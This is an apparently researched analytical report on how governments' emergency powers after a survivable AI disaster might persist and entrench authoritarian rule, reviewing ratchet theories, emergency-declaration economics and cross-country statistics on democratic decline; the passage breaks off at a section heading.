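# Emergency powers after an AI disaster and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule

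## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments take on extra powers in wars, epidemics and waves of terrorism, and they would probably do so after a disaster caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on law and on AI risk worry that new powers of surveillance and control over AI could outlast the emergency and help their holders stay in power until nobody can remove them. A disaster that civilisation survives could therefore still leave the future permanently worse.

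*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture on American presidential power, describes a hypothetical emergency in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours the president invokes a statute on international economic transactions, another on industrial production, and powers that presidents claim directly from the Constitution. AI systems begin to monitor all network traffic, algorithms screen financial transactions, and compliance monitoring spreads across critical infrastructure. The crisis passes in perhaps 48 hours, but nobody dismantles the monitoring, and the next emergency adds to it.

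The story could continue in a way Rozenshtein does not describe. A few years later, power has long been restored, but the monitoring continues with a budget, a staff and contractors, and the police have found other uses for it. A president facing a close election can see which of his opponents are talking to which donors. This need not happen, since Congress might have cut off the money, a court might have shut the system down, or the public might have voted the president out over the blackout.

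### Five steps

The bad version of the story has five steps:

1. A survivable AI disaster happens.
2. Governments or companies expand their powers in response.
3. The powers persist after the danger has passed.
4. The people who hold the powers become entrenched.
5. The entrenchment hardens into lock-in.

A survivable AI disaster is an event in which AI, or people using AI, do great harm but leave civilisation able to recover. The threshold for great harm is a matter of choice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, define an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. That is an adequate minimum, but events above it vary enormously in scale, and one that kills fifty people would hardly provoke the same response as one that kills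 a million.

Emergency powers are those a government may use only, or more freely, during an emergency. A formal declaration of a state of emergency activates them. After an AI disaster, likely powers include mass monitoring of networks, limits on who may use the most capable systems, and a shutdown power, which is legal authority to order a company to slow, suspend or switch off an AI system. The obvious target is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A developer can also gain power, even if no law changes, by restricting its best model to a few approved customers and monitoring what they do with it.

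Emergency powers persist when they remain available after the danger that justified them has gone. The ratchet effect is the claim that government power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. Legislators who fear this can add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. After an AI disaster, it may be hard to tell when the danger has gone, because copies of the model behind an attack may still be on thousands of computers. In that case, keeping some of the powers could be sensible. Rozenshtein expects AI to strengthen America's adversaries so much that the threat never recedes, which would give presidents a permanent reason to keep all of their emergency powers.

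Entrenchment means changes that make those in power much harder to remove or constrain. A power can last for decades without entrenching anyone. A right to inspect data centres, for example, does not help a government win elections. Entrenchment also differs from autocratization, which is a measurable decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether or not democracy ends. If a government weakens the courts and the press but still loses the next election and leaves its successor to repair them, the country has autocratized without its rulers entrenching themselves.

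Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that the arrangement lasts indefinitely, or for a very long time. It requires stronger assumptions about the future than the other four steps. Past rulers who meant to stay in power for ever have died, quarrelled with their generals or lost wars, so anyone who predicts lock-in has to explain why such events would no longer end a regime.

### The steps as probabilities

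Write D for the disaster, X for the expansion of powers, K for the powers being kept, E for entrenchment and L for lock-in. The vertical bar means "given that". The probability of the whole sequence is then

Pr(D, X, K, E, L) = Pr(D) × Pr(X | D) × Pr(K | D, X) × Pr(E | D, X, K) × Pr(L | D, X, K, E)

Someone who finds every step "fairly plausible" could give each one a probability of one half or one fifth, and the difference greatly changes the probability of the whole sequence. Assume, for illustration, that a disaster has happened and that each of the four later steps is equally likely once the steps before it have occurred. If each has a probability of one half, the whole sequence follows about 6 per cent of the time; if each has a probability of one fifth, it follows 0.16 per cent of the time.

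The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related difficulty in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He noted that some people are particularly concerned about "double catastrophes", but that two independent events with a probability of one in a hundred each coincide only once in ten thousand times. Arguments of this kind are weak unless the events are linked. Each of the five steps is supposed to supply the means or the motive for the next, which is why the terms in the formula are conditional, but each link still needs evidence. Showing that governments often seize powers in a crisis, and separately that some regimes last a long time, does not help if the regimes that last are not the ones that seized powers in a crisis.

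Even a high probability for the whole sequence would not settle how much harm the disaster did, because the same rulers might have locked themselves in without it. The quantity that counts is a difference:

Effect of a disaster on the chance of lock-in = Pr(L | D) − Pr(L | no D)

Here L covers lock-in by every route, and the two worlds must differ only in the disaster and its consequences. If lock-in has a 3 per cent chance in the calm world and a 4 per cent chance in the disaster world, the disaster adds one percentage point. Even if every lock-in in the disaster world came about through the five steps, and historians there blamed the grid attack, in as many as three out of four cases the rulers would have achieved lock-in without the attack. The amount such disasters add to total risk is the difference between the two chances multiplied by the probability that a disaster happens.

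The difference can also be negative. A disaster might discredit a government that was drifting towards permanent rule, or frighten a legislature into passing limits on surveillance that it would not have passed otherwise. Counting only the bad sequences would miss these cases.

### Why permanent bad rule can count as an existential catastrophe

The philosophers who made existential risk a subject of study use the term more broadly than ordinary speech does, where an existential threat is one that might kill everybody. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the two standard definitions. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the subject in 2002, defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines it as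 a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including through lock-in of bad rule.

Potential here means the good futures still open to humanity. Extinction rules out all of them, and on this view that loss, on top of the deaths, sets extinction apart from other disasters. But humanity can also lose those futures and survive. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, listed three kinds of existential catastrophe: a world without humans, a world in which civilisation has collapsed for good, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described the last of these as a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and confined people to extremely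 constrained lives. He granted that this might still sound technologically impossible, but he thought it would not require much change from present trends.

Ord's regime is global, a condition that the five steps leave out. Lock-in must be widespread as well as lasting to count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship in one country would be terrible for its people, but most of humanity's potential would survive elsewhere unless that country came to dominate the rest of the world or many other countries also became permanent dictatorships.

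Philosophers also disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveyed the options, including whether to define it by how things turn out (ex post) or by the prospects at the time (ex ante). The choice matters a good deal for tyranny. A world regime might look unshakeable but fall after four hundred years. Humanity would never have lost its potential if judged by the outcome, but would have lost nearly all of it if judged by the prospects in the regime's first century. Nobody living under such a regime could tell whether it would eventually fall. Someone who puts little weight on the far future can drop the last step of the argument and still have plenty of reason to care about the first four.

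The disaster at the start of the sequence may be what Ord calls an existential risk factor, something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, even if it poses no such risk directly. It is not itself an existential catastrophe, since civilisation recovers from it. Ord's standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He told 80,000 Hours that one can measure its effect by imagining that such a war were ruled out for the coming century and asking how far total existential risk would fall. He guessed about a tenth, which is roughly one chance in sixty, since he put the total at one in six. This is the same comparison between two worlds as above, applied to all existential risks together.

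Ord warned that almost any social problem can pass for a risk factor if one tries hard enough, and that people may use the label to justify work they already wanted to do. Risk factors also overlap, so their sizes need not add up to the total. For example, an AI disaster that leads to a great-power war would be counted under both.

### Who makes the argument, and the opposite worry

The idea that politicians tend to seek more power in times of crisis is older than its application to AI. Luke Kemp warned of this tendency in a BBC article that appears in *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

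*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applied a version of this argument to AI. It described how individuals and small groups might use AI to engineer pandemics, release uncontrolled agents or spread disinformation. Governments might respond with intense surveillance and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. This could "easily become an overcorrection" that allows a totalitarian regime to emerge, which AI then helps to make permanent. The paper also warned that corporations could use control of powerful AI to drown out citizens' voices in politics. But the governments in this account are trying to reduce a risk, and fear of a disaster might be enough to make them act. If so, some of the surveillance would have come without a disaster, and the disaster itself adds less than the power grid story suggests.

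Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, described the middle steps of the sequence for the United States. He gave three reasons why the American system would allow the powers to grow and stay: presidents act before Congress can react, classification hides the details, and courts defer on national security. He added that the president's own AI systems might soon help decide what counts as an emergency. His sequence ends in a constitutional autocracy in the United States, which is well short of permanent rule over humanity. Neither he nor Hendrycks and colleagues gave a numerical estimate for any of the steps.

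Other people worry that governments will have too little power when they need it. Zhang and colleagues reported that the national emergency plan China released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but that the means of preparing for AI incidents remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk and to make frontier model developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model becomes dangerously capable.

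The two worries are in tension, but one person can hold both. Hendrycks and colleagues called for a balance between access to AI and governments' surveillance powers. Ord told Fitch that institutions that take to heart the idea that they can never fail even once might "protectively overreach" and diminish humanity's potential in a different way. An emergency power that prevents an engineered pandemic could lower total existential risk even if it made lock-in somewhat more likely. A weak response to a first disaster might also allow a second, after which the public would accept far greater powers.

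### What different kinds of evidence can show

No survivable AI disaster has yet gone through all five steps, so the evidence has to come from other sources, and each kind of evidence covers only some of the steps.

Formal theory can show why a government that cares about its own survival would take emergency powers and refuse to give them back, and under what conditions it would return them. Observation is needed to find out how often those conditions hold. Statistical studies compare many countries over many years to estimate how far democratic institutions decline after an emergency. These estimates are difficult to make because governments choose when to declare an emergency. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may use a crisis as a pretext, in which case that aim causes both the declaration and the decline. Good studies are designed to separate the effect of the emergency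 from the leader's aims, for example by looking at natural disasters, whose timing no leader controls. They still measure only averages over a few years or decades, for emergencies that had nothing to do with AI.

Case histories give details that averages leave out, such as who asked for a power, what happened on the day it was due to expire, and whether a court or an election ended it. But historians write more about powers that stayed than about powers that lapsed quietly, and a collection containing only powers that stayed would make persistence look inevitable.

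In survey experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different descriptions of a threat and compare what each group will accept. Randomisation lets them attribute differences between the groups to the descriptions. But people are answering at a single point in time about an imagined event. Public consent is also only one of the things that decide whether powers grow or persist, since a government may act without it.

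Field studies of AI surveillance are relevant to entrenchment because they examine systems that police forces actually use. They can show whether cameras and algorithms reduce protest or help officials find dissidents. But most opportunities for this research arise where rulers were already secure, so the results may not apply to a democracy in its first year of emergency rule.

The responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence of what governments and companies do when AI causes harm. They can show which powers officials turned to and whether companies restricted their own systems, but because they are only months old, they cannot show whether a power will still be in force in ten years. An incident that kills nobody is also weak evidence of how a government would behave after one that kills thousands. Research on legal limits has a similar gap. It can show how often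 legislatures let emergency powers expire under a sunset clause, but mostly in emergencies smaller than the AI disaster this report considers.

There can be no direct evidence of lock-in, because every regime in history has either ended or may still end. The case for this last step of the argument has to rest on how past regimes fell and on whether AI would prevent regimes from falling in those ways.

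## Theory of why governments take emergency powers and keep them

The best-known theory of the ratchet effect comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) tried to explain how the American federal government, which did very little in 1890, came to run or regulate much of the economy. Higgs thought government would have grown even without crises, but that many of its largest expansions came during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that it never fully reversed them.

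### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs divides each crisis into five stages (quoted in Lanke, 2014, *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*). Before the crisis, government grows slowly for ordinary reasons, such as demand for sewers and paved streets in expanding cities. When the crisis begins, government quickly takes on new powers (expansion), and it holds them while the danger lasts (maturity). Afterwards it gives up many of them (retrenchment). It then returns to slow growth, but from a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis.

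Anyone who claims to have found a ratchet needs an estimate of what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose an index of government power stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 per cent a year. Over four years, a war raises it to 150 and demobilisation lowers it to 115. Without the war it would have reached 108, so the war has left government about 6 per cent more powerful by this measure. If growth resumes at 2 per cent, that gap never closes. If it resumes at 1 per cent, the gap closes in about six years and the war has no lasting effect.

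Spending alone is a poor measure of government power, because some of the greatest powers cost almost nothing. In 1916 Congress allowed the president to place compulsory orders with factories in wartime and seize the plant of any owner who refused. A few lines in an army spending bill that summer let him take over transport, and sixteen months later the government used them to take control of the railways. Higgs thought the low visible cost was part of the appeal. A government that relies on volunteers has to pay enough to attract them, and taxpayers see the bill. If it drafts men at low pay, the conscripts bear much of the cost, which never appears in the government's accounts. Voters turn against a policy as they see its costs rise, so officials have a reason to prefer compulsion.

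Higgs's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* distinguishes the size, scope and power of government, which people confuse when they talk about big government. Size is how much the government spends and taxes and how many people it employs. Scope is the number of separate matters it tries to control. Power is its authority and capacity to use coercive force effectively. These can change at different times. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately increased the government's scope and power, but took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending.

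Retrenchment is part of the theory. For instance, the government gave the railways back in 1920. Higgs gave four reasons why retrenchment stops partway and the government keeps some of its new power.

- **Statutes** stay on the books after their purpose has gone. A 1917 law on trading with the enemy let the president restrict dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt used it in March 1933 to close the banks.
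- **Agencies** survive, or their rules do. The labour board of the First World War protected the right to join a union and bargain collectively, and the labour laws of the 1930s repeated its provisions almost word for word.
- **Court precedents** make the next expansion easier to defend. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that Congress had passed to prevent a national rail strike. In 1934 the Court relied on that decision when it upheld emergency relief for people in debt.
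- **Beliefs** change. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to want it after fifteen years of depression and war.

Higgs gives the most weight to beliefs about what government should do. The depression of the 1890s was severe, but President Grover Cleveland's government offered no work relief and fixed no farm prices, because most people thought these were not the government's job. It did intervene forcefully against strikers in Chicago, because keeping order was an accepted task. On this account, a crisis expands government power only if the public is willing to let government act, and living through the crisis makes the public more willing next time.

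### Reasons to keep a power

Beliefs change slowly, and officials often have more immediate reasons to keep a power. The simplest is that people earn a living from it. Lanke quotes a passage in which Higgs says that a hundred firms received two-thirds of American war business during the Second World War, and that "no grand conspiracy" was needed because large firms could deliver quickly. Such firms and the officials involved know what they would lose if the programme ended, while each taxpayer would barely notice the saving. But a programme that benefits firms and officials may also still be useful. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) describes a paper by Denkyirah and March on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. The paper treats continued federal funding after the emergency as a sign of a ratchet. But the virus was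 still circulating, so we can't tell from the funding alone whether the partnerships or the disease kept it going.

Governments also have a reason to keep a system once they have paid to build it, even if nobody lobbies for it. For example, a government might respond to an AI attack on the power grid by building a $1 billion network monitoring system that costs $50 million a year to run and prevents $80 million of damage a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the lifetime benefit is worth $1.6 billion and the lifetime cost is $2 billion, so a calm government would not have built it. Once the system exists, the $1 billion cannot be recovered, and the government only has to compare the $80 million annual benefit with the $50 million running cost. Keeping the system is sensible on those figures, although they leave out any harm to privacy or political freedom.

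Blame is probably the hardest of these to deal with. A minister who removes a security measure gets little credit if nothing happens, but she may lose her career if an attack follows. Even if the measure would not have stopped the attack, her opponents will say that it would have. She therefore has to worry about every attack, although removing the measure harms the public only if it would have prevented one. Each new attack also creates pressure for further measures. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) warned of a "destructive cycle" of repressive laws, in which four or five attacks on the scale of 11 September would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

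### Declaring an emergency as a calculation

Higgs says less about why one government declares an emergency and another does not after a similar shock. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt treat the declaration as a choice by leaders who look mainly to their own interests. In simplified form, a leader declares an emergency when

B > C(legal) + C(political)

B is the value to the leader of the powers that a declaration grants. The legal cost is the difficulty of getting a declaration through the constitution's procedures, and the political cost is the support the leader loses by making one.

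Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) measure the legal side in *This time is different?* with a two-part index. The cost part records who may declare an emergency, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The benefit part records whether the executive may then dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, expropriate property and censor the media. Both parts run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for constitutions that favour the executive.

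Their earlier work found some support for each term. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that an easier procedure leads governments to declare more emergencies after natural disasters but not after political turmoil, perhaps because a leader who fears a coup will declare one whatever the procedure. The risk of political damage seems to matter too. In a sample of 79 countries with Western-style constitutions, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* that governments were less likely to declare an emergency after terrorism in an election year.

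Bjørnskov and Voigt could test this unusually well during Covid, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. The benefit part of the index strongly predicted which governments declared one, while the ease of declaring did not. When a constitution scored one-tenth of the scale higher on benefits to the executive, the odds of a declaration on any given day were slightly more than double. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that governments had acted to maximise their power and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their estimates contradict the second conclusion, since governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose.

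The inference about motive is also weaker than it looks, because generous powers attract public-spirited leaders as well as selfish ones. A leader who cares only about saving lives has more reason to declare an emergency if doing so lets her close schools and restrict travel. Powers to censor or to dissolve parliament would be more revealing of motive, since neither does much against a virus, but the index combines them with powers that do. How governments used their powers is better evidence, though the results are mixed. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than governments that had not. But among autocracies, 52 per cent of those with generous emergency provisions arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with limited ones.

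A leader can also act without declaring an emergency. India imposed a strict national lockdown by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued some fifty emergency decrees without a declaration. Among democracies where the executive had weak decree powers, 79 per cent declared an emergency, compared with 41 or 60 per cent where decree powers were strong, depending on how much a declaration would add to the executive's powers. Counting only formal emergencies would therefore miss much of what governments do after a disaster, including one caused by AI.

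Governments also don't always follow the written procedure. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful and found that autocracies broke the law more often than democracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. This suggests that democratic habits alone do not reliably keep emergency rule within the law.

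The same calculation applies to ending an emergency. A leader will keep the powers as long as they are worth more to her than the trouble of keeping them. Bjørnskov and Voigt provide some support for this in *State of Emergency* (2024), where they find that countries took longer to return to their previous condition when a declaration gave the executive substantially more power.

### Sweden, and growth without war

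The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Higgs, arguing that most government growth would probably have happened without wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and many grew quickly in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, at first found the Swedish case devastating for Higgs, but changed his mind in a 2014 post on the economics website Econlib. He argued that Sweden had still faced a crisis even though it avoided the fighting, since its government spending rose by 25 percentage points of national output during the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States. Cowen replied that this weakened Higgs's case further, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend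 after the wartime spike. Caplan answered that the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that some of the wartime increase had remained.

The spending table in Higgs's encyclopedia entry partly supports each side. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending in Britain doubled from 12.7 to 26.2 per cent of GDP, while in neutral Sweden it rose only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent. British spending had reached 30 per cent by 1937, which looks like a ratchet effect from the war. But Sweden's largest increase, from 31 to 60 per cent, came between 1960 and 1980, without a war or depression. So crises can raise spending for a long time, but a government can also grow very large without them.

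Higgs complained in the comments on Caplan's post that the discussion had little to do with what he had claimed. He gave a fuller answer in an essay for the Independent Institute, *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*. He wrote that economists had treated a theory about the scope and power of government as a theory about spending, and had then rejected it because it did not fit every country and period. He gave the example of the lawyers and academics who worked in the War Department and the intelligence service during the Second World War. They went home with contacts and a taste for power, and some of them shaped American foreign policy for decades, an influence that spending figures would not measure.

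This is a fair reply to Cowen, but if the ratchet works mainly through attitudes and personal networks, it is much harder to tell whether one has occurred. The 2025 symposium in *The Independent Review*, an Independent Institute journal, adds to this difficulty. Hall and Yonk say in their introduction that the framework allows for other causes of growth, which answers the Swedish objection. The papers then extend the framework to new cases. One attributes the American nuclear arsenal to the combined effect of several crises, and its later shrinkage to ideology. Another describes a ratchet between two countries, in which each government's expansion is a crisis for the other, so neither has much chance to retrench. That could easily apply to the United States and China after an AI disaster. But a theory that explains some growth by crises, other growth by other causes, and shrinkage by ideology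 risks fitting any outcome.

Some critics also object to the ideology behind Higgs's work. He is a libertarian, and he tends to count state regulation as an expansion of control and the market as the absence of control. But markets also depend on law. When Congress protected union members from dismissal, it gave workers a power that property and contract law had previously given to employers. Whether this made government larger or only changed which side it backed depends partly on one's view of the earlier law. The objection is strongest for economic regulation, which fills most of the book, and weaker for powers to detain people without trial or read their messages, which few people of any politics would call neutral.

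### Posner and Vermeule's defence of deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, also criticized the ratchet theory, but on different grounds. Civil libertarians had used the theory to argue that judges should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in an emergency as in normal times, because any rights given up would be lost for good. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) replied that the theory lacks a mechanism to explain why executive power can rise in a crisis but cannot fall afterwards. A court that defers to the president during a war can stop deferring when the war ends.

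Posner and Vermeule also thought the theory made implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency powers. If every such power became permanent, voters and legislators would presumably notice and take it into account the next time a president asked for one. The ratchet theory seems to depend on their being surprised again and again. Posner and Vermeule thought technology and population change explained the long rise of presidential power better than emergencies did. They added that individual rights had arguably been growing over the long run, which a theory of ever-shrinking liberty does not account for.

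Posner and Vermeule argue instead that governments trade liberty against security, and that a greater threat justifies a different trade. In an emergency the executive can act faster than a legislature or a court and usually knows more. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) therefore argues that judges should uphold emergency measures as long as the government has some rational basis for them. Replying to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule (2004) write that public support for tougher security after an attack may come from "a simple recalculation of costs" rather than panic. They also doubt that a ratchet would always be bad, since an emergency can free a country from arrangements that were failing.

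Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, added evidence that legislatures do not grant every power executives request in an emergency. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress refused to authorise force against all future terrorism and aggression, limiting it to those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them. When the administration sought to detain foreigners indefinitely on security grounds without judicial review, Congress allowed seven days and added court review. After the London bombings of 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for the power to hold terrorism suspects for up to ninety days and lost the vote. Vermeule argued that fear and urgency gave the executives an opportunity to seek new powers but also gave their opponents bargaining power.

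These cases are evidence against the idea of a blank cheque. They are weaker evidence against a ratchet, because they concern how much power governments gained rather than how much they later gave back. Vermeule accepts that executives usually gain some power after an attack, and notes that Congress eventually made permanent most of the surveillance provisions it had passed with an expiry date.

The objection that no mechanism makes emergency powers last is stronger, but it works best against claims about courts. Judges can decide that a wartime precedent does not apply in peacetime if they want to. An agency with a budget to protect, or a minister afraid of blame, has a reason to keep emergency powers regardless of what judges do. Voters may also reasonably accept a power they expect to last because the present danger seems worse, and the people harmed by that power thirty years later may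 have been too young to vote when it was introduced.

Deference also depends on being able to tell when the emergency is over, which may be hard after an AI attack. The executive might be the only body with the information needed to judge. Posner and Vermeule trust the executive because it has better information, but that advantage would then also make its claims about the threat very hard to check.

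### What would count against each theory

Higgs's theory would be doubtful if legal powers regularly returned to their earlier trend within, say, ten years after crises in countries where the public already accepted an active state. Researchers would have to measure public attitudes before the crisis. Otherwise a defender could explain away any failed prediction by claiming that the public had not accepted an active state.

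Bjørnskov and Voigt predict that equally severe shocks will produce different responses under different constitutions, with more emergency declarations and slower recoveries where leaders gain more from declaring an emergency. Their account would fail if the severity of the disaster explained nearly all the differences in response and the powers available to leaders explained almost none. To tell selfish leaders from conscientious ones, researchers would also have to distinguish powers that help against the danger from powers that only help against opponents.

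If Posner and Vermeule are right, emergency powers should rise and fall with the threat, and governments should sometimes keep them too long and sometimes give them up too early. Evidence that governments make the first mistake far more often than the second would count heavily against the theory. Keeping a power while the threat persists would not count against it, and many lasting powers could fall into this category if, as Rozenshtein expects, AI keeps the threat from ever receding.

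None of these tests would show whether the resulting government was authoritarian. Sweden's government spent 64 per cent of GDP in 1996, about twice the American share, but Swedish voters could still remove it. A ruler who postpones elections, closes the courts and arrests editors may hardly change the budget. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) measures autocratization, which is closer to the danger of authoritarian rule than any measure of how much a government does.

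Size, scope and power describe what a government can do, while accountability concerns who can find out what it has done, overrule it and replace it. A public agency that licenses frontier models, publishes its decisions and sometimes loses in court makes government bigger without making it much less accountable. A small secret office that reads opposition politicians' messages makes government less accountable while barely adding to its size. Growth can still lead to a loss of accountability, because the licensing agency may later come under a president who threatens to suspend the licence of any company that helps his rivals. Whether he succeeds depends on whether the courts, the legislature and the agency's own staff can still refuse him.

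## Statistical studies of emergencies across countries

Lührmann and Rooney's study is the most direct statistical test of whether emergency rule damages democracy. It covers 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and finds that they were much more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. The reason is hard to establish. Emergency powers may help leaders weaken democracy, but leaders who already want to weaken it may also be the ones who declare emergencies.

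### Sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016

Lührmann and Rooney measured decline with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which asks more than 3,000 country experts to score features of political life such as the fairness of elections and the freedom of the press. They identified episodes of autocratization using the method in *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg 2018). A decline counts as an episode only if a country's score on an index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.1. This threshold excludes small changes that might only reflect disagreement among the experts.

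The two researchers explained their results for general readers in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They counted 54 cases of democracy eroding substantially or breaking down in about forty years. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most, elected rulers gradually removed the limits on their own power.

Lührmann and Rooney combined these cases with two existing sources on declared states of emergency. They compared years in which a democracy was under an emergency with years in which it was not, holding constant other factors that affect democracy, including economic development and inequality. If poor countries have both more emergencies and weaker institutions, for example, a comparison without these controls would attribute some of the effects of poverty to emergencies.

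*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), the first version of the study, found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The 2020 version raised the figure to 75 per cent. The increase probably came from changes to the coding or the statistical model, since both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years. If so, the estimate depends noticeably on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. The interpretation also changed. The 2019 version called emergencies a "potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" that might also speed up its decay, while the 2020 version put more weight on the emergencies themselves.

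A relative increase of 75 per cent could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 1.75 per cent or from 40 per cent to 70 per cent, so interpreting it requires a base rate. The counts give a rough one. Sixty democracies observed for 43 years would give 2,580 country-years (one country observed for one year). If all 54 declines happened in those countries, a decline began in about 2.1 per cent of country-years. If the yearly risk without an emergency is 2 per cent, it rises during an emergency to 3.2 per cent under the 2019 estimate and 3.5 per cent under the 2020 estimate, or 12 to 15 extra declines per thousand country-years of emergency rule.

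The true base rate is probably higher, because many of these countries were democracies for only part of the period. If the average country was a democracy for half that time, the yearly risk of decline would be about 4 per cent without an emergency and 6.4 or 7 per cent with one. On either assumption, most democracies get through a year of emergency rule without a decline.

If the relationship is causal, the length of an emergency matters a great deal. With a base rate of 2 per cent a year, one year of emergency rule adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a decline. Over ten years, the chance is 18 per cent without an emergency and 30 per cent with one, assuming the yearly effect stays the same. A democracy that ends its emergencies quickly would avoid most of the added risk, even if it declares them often.

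Good Authority also reported that 86 per cent of the democratic declines that coincided with a state of emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. The rate is similar for declines in general, though the two samples do not match exactly. According to the University of Gothenburg's *More and more democracies are creeping towards dictatorships*, 60 of the 75 democracies that had gone through autocratization became dictatorships (80 per cent). Once a serious decline has begun, democracy usually collapses with or without an emergency. If emergency rule has a distinctive effect, it is more likely to start declines than to increase the chance that they end in collapse.

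### Leaders who would have weakened democracy anyway

Differences between leaders could produce a result like this even if emergency powers did no harm. Suppose one leader in ten wants to dismantle democracy. A democratic decline begins in 10 per cent of these leaders' years in office and 1 per cent of other leaders' years, whether or not an emergency is in force. The would-be autocrats govern under an emergency 25 per cent of the time, and the others 10 per cent. A researcher who cannot tell the two kinds of leader apart would find that a decline began in about 3.0 per cent of emergency years and 1.8 per cent of other years. Emergencies would appear to raise the risk by 68 per cent, which is between the two published estimates.

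Controlling for wealth and inequality does not solve this problem, because a rich country can elect a would-be autocrat. Researchers would need to measure what each leader intended before the emergency. They could use party programmes, earlier attacks on judges or a decline in democracy that had already begun, but ambitious politicians have good reasons to hide their plans.

The effects of a state of emergency are also hard to separate from those of the crisis behind it. An armed insurgency might lead a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, by driving candidates out of whole regions or making generals more powerful. Democracy might have declined just as much if the government had fought the insurgents under ordinary law. In a coup, soldiers may declare an emergency hours after seizing the television station. That emergency is part of the breakdown and cannot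 have caused it.

A subtler problem is that a strict but temporary emergency can look like a decline in measures of democracy, because a ban on public meetings lowers a country's freedom of association by definition. Experts may also judge a country more harshly because they know its government has declared an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's threshold screens out small changes, but a severe lockdown or curfew could still cross it.

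Studies can also err in the other direction, underestimating the danger of some emergencies by grouping them with safer ones. Governments declare emergencies after floods as well as after attempted coups, and an emergency in one flooded province gives a president little opportunity to jail opponents. *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024) made the two kinds easier to separate with a dataset of declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022 that records, where possible, the area each declaration targeted.

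Studies that look only at countries in democratic decline cannot show how often emergency rule damages democracy, because they leave out countries where leaders used the same powers and democracy survived. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, compared five formerly stable democracies that had all gone through substantial autocratization. It found that leaders had used formal emergency powers and other extraordinary powers that worked in much the same way, and had used the language of emergency to present their measures as urgent. The comparison is still useful evidence of how emergency rule can damage a democracy.

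Researchers cannot assign emergencies to countries at random. The best available alternative is to study shocks that leaders did not choose, such as terrorist attacks, recessions, storms or viruses, though each is only a partial substitute for random assignment.

### Terrorist attacks and rights

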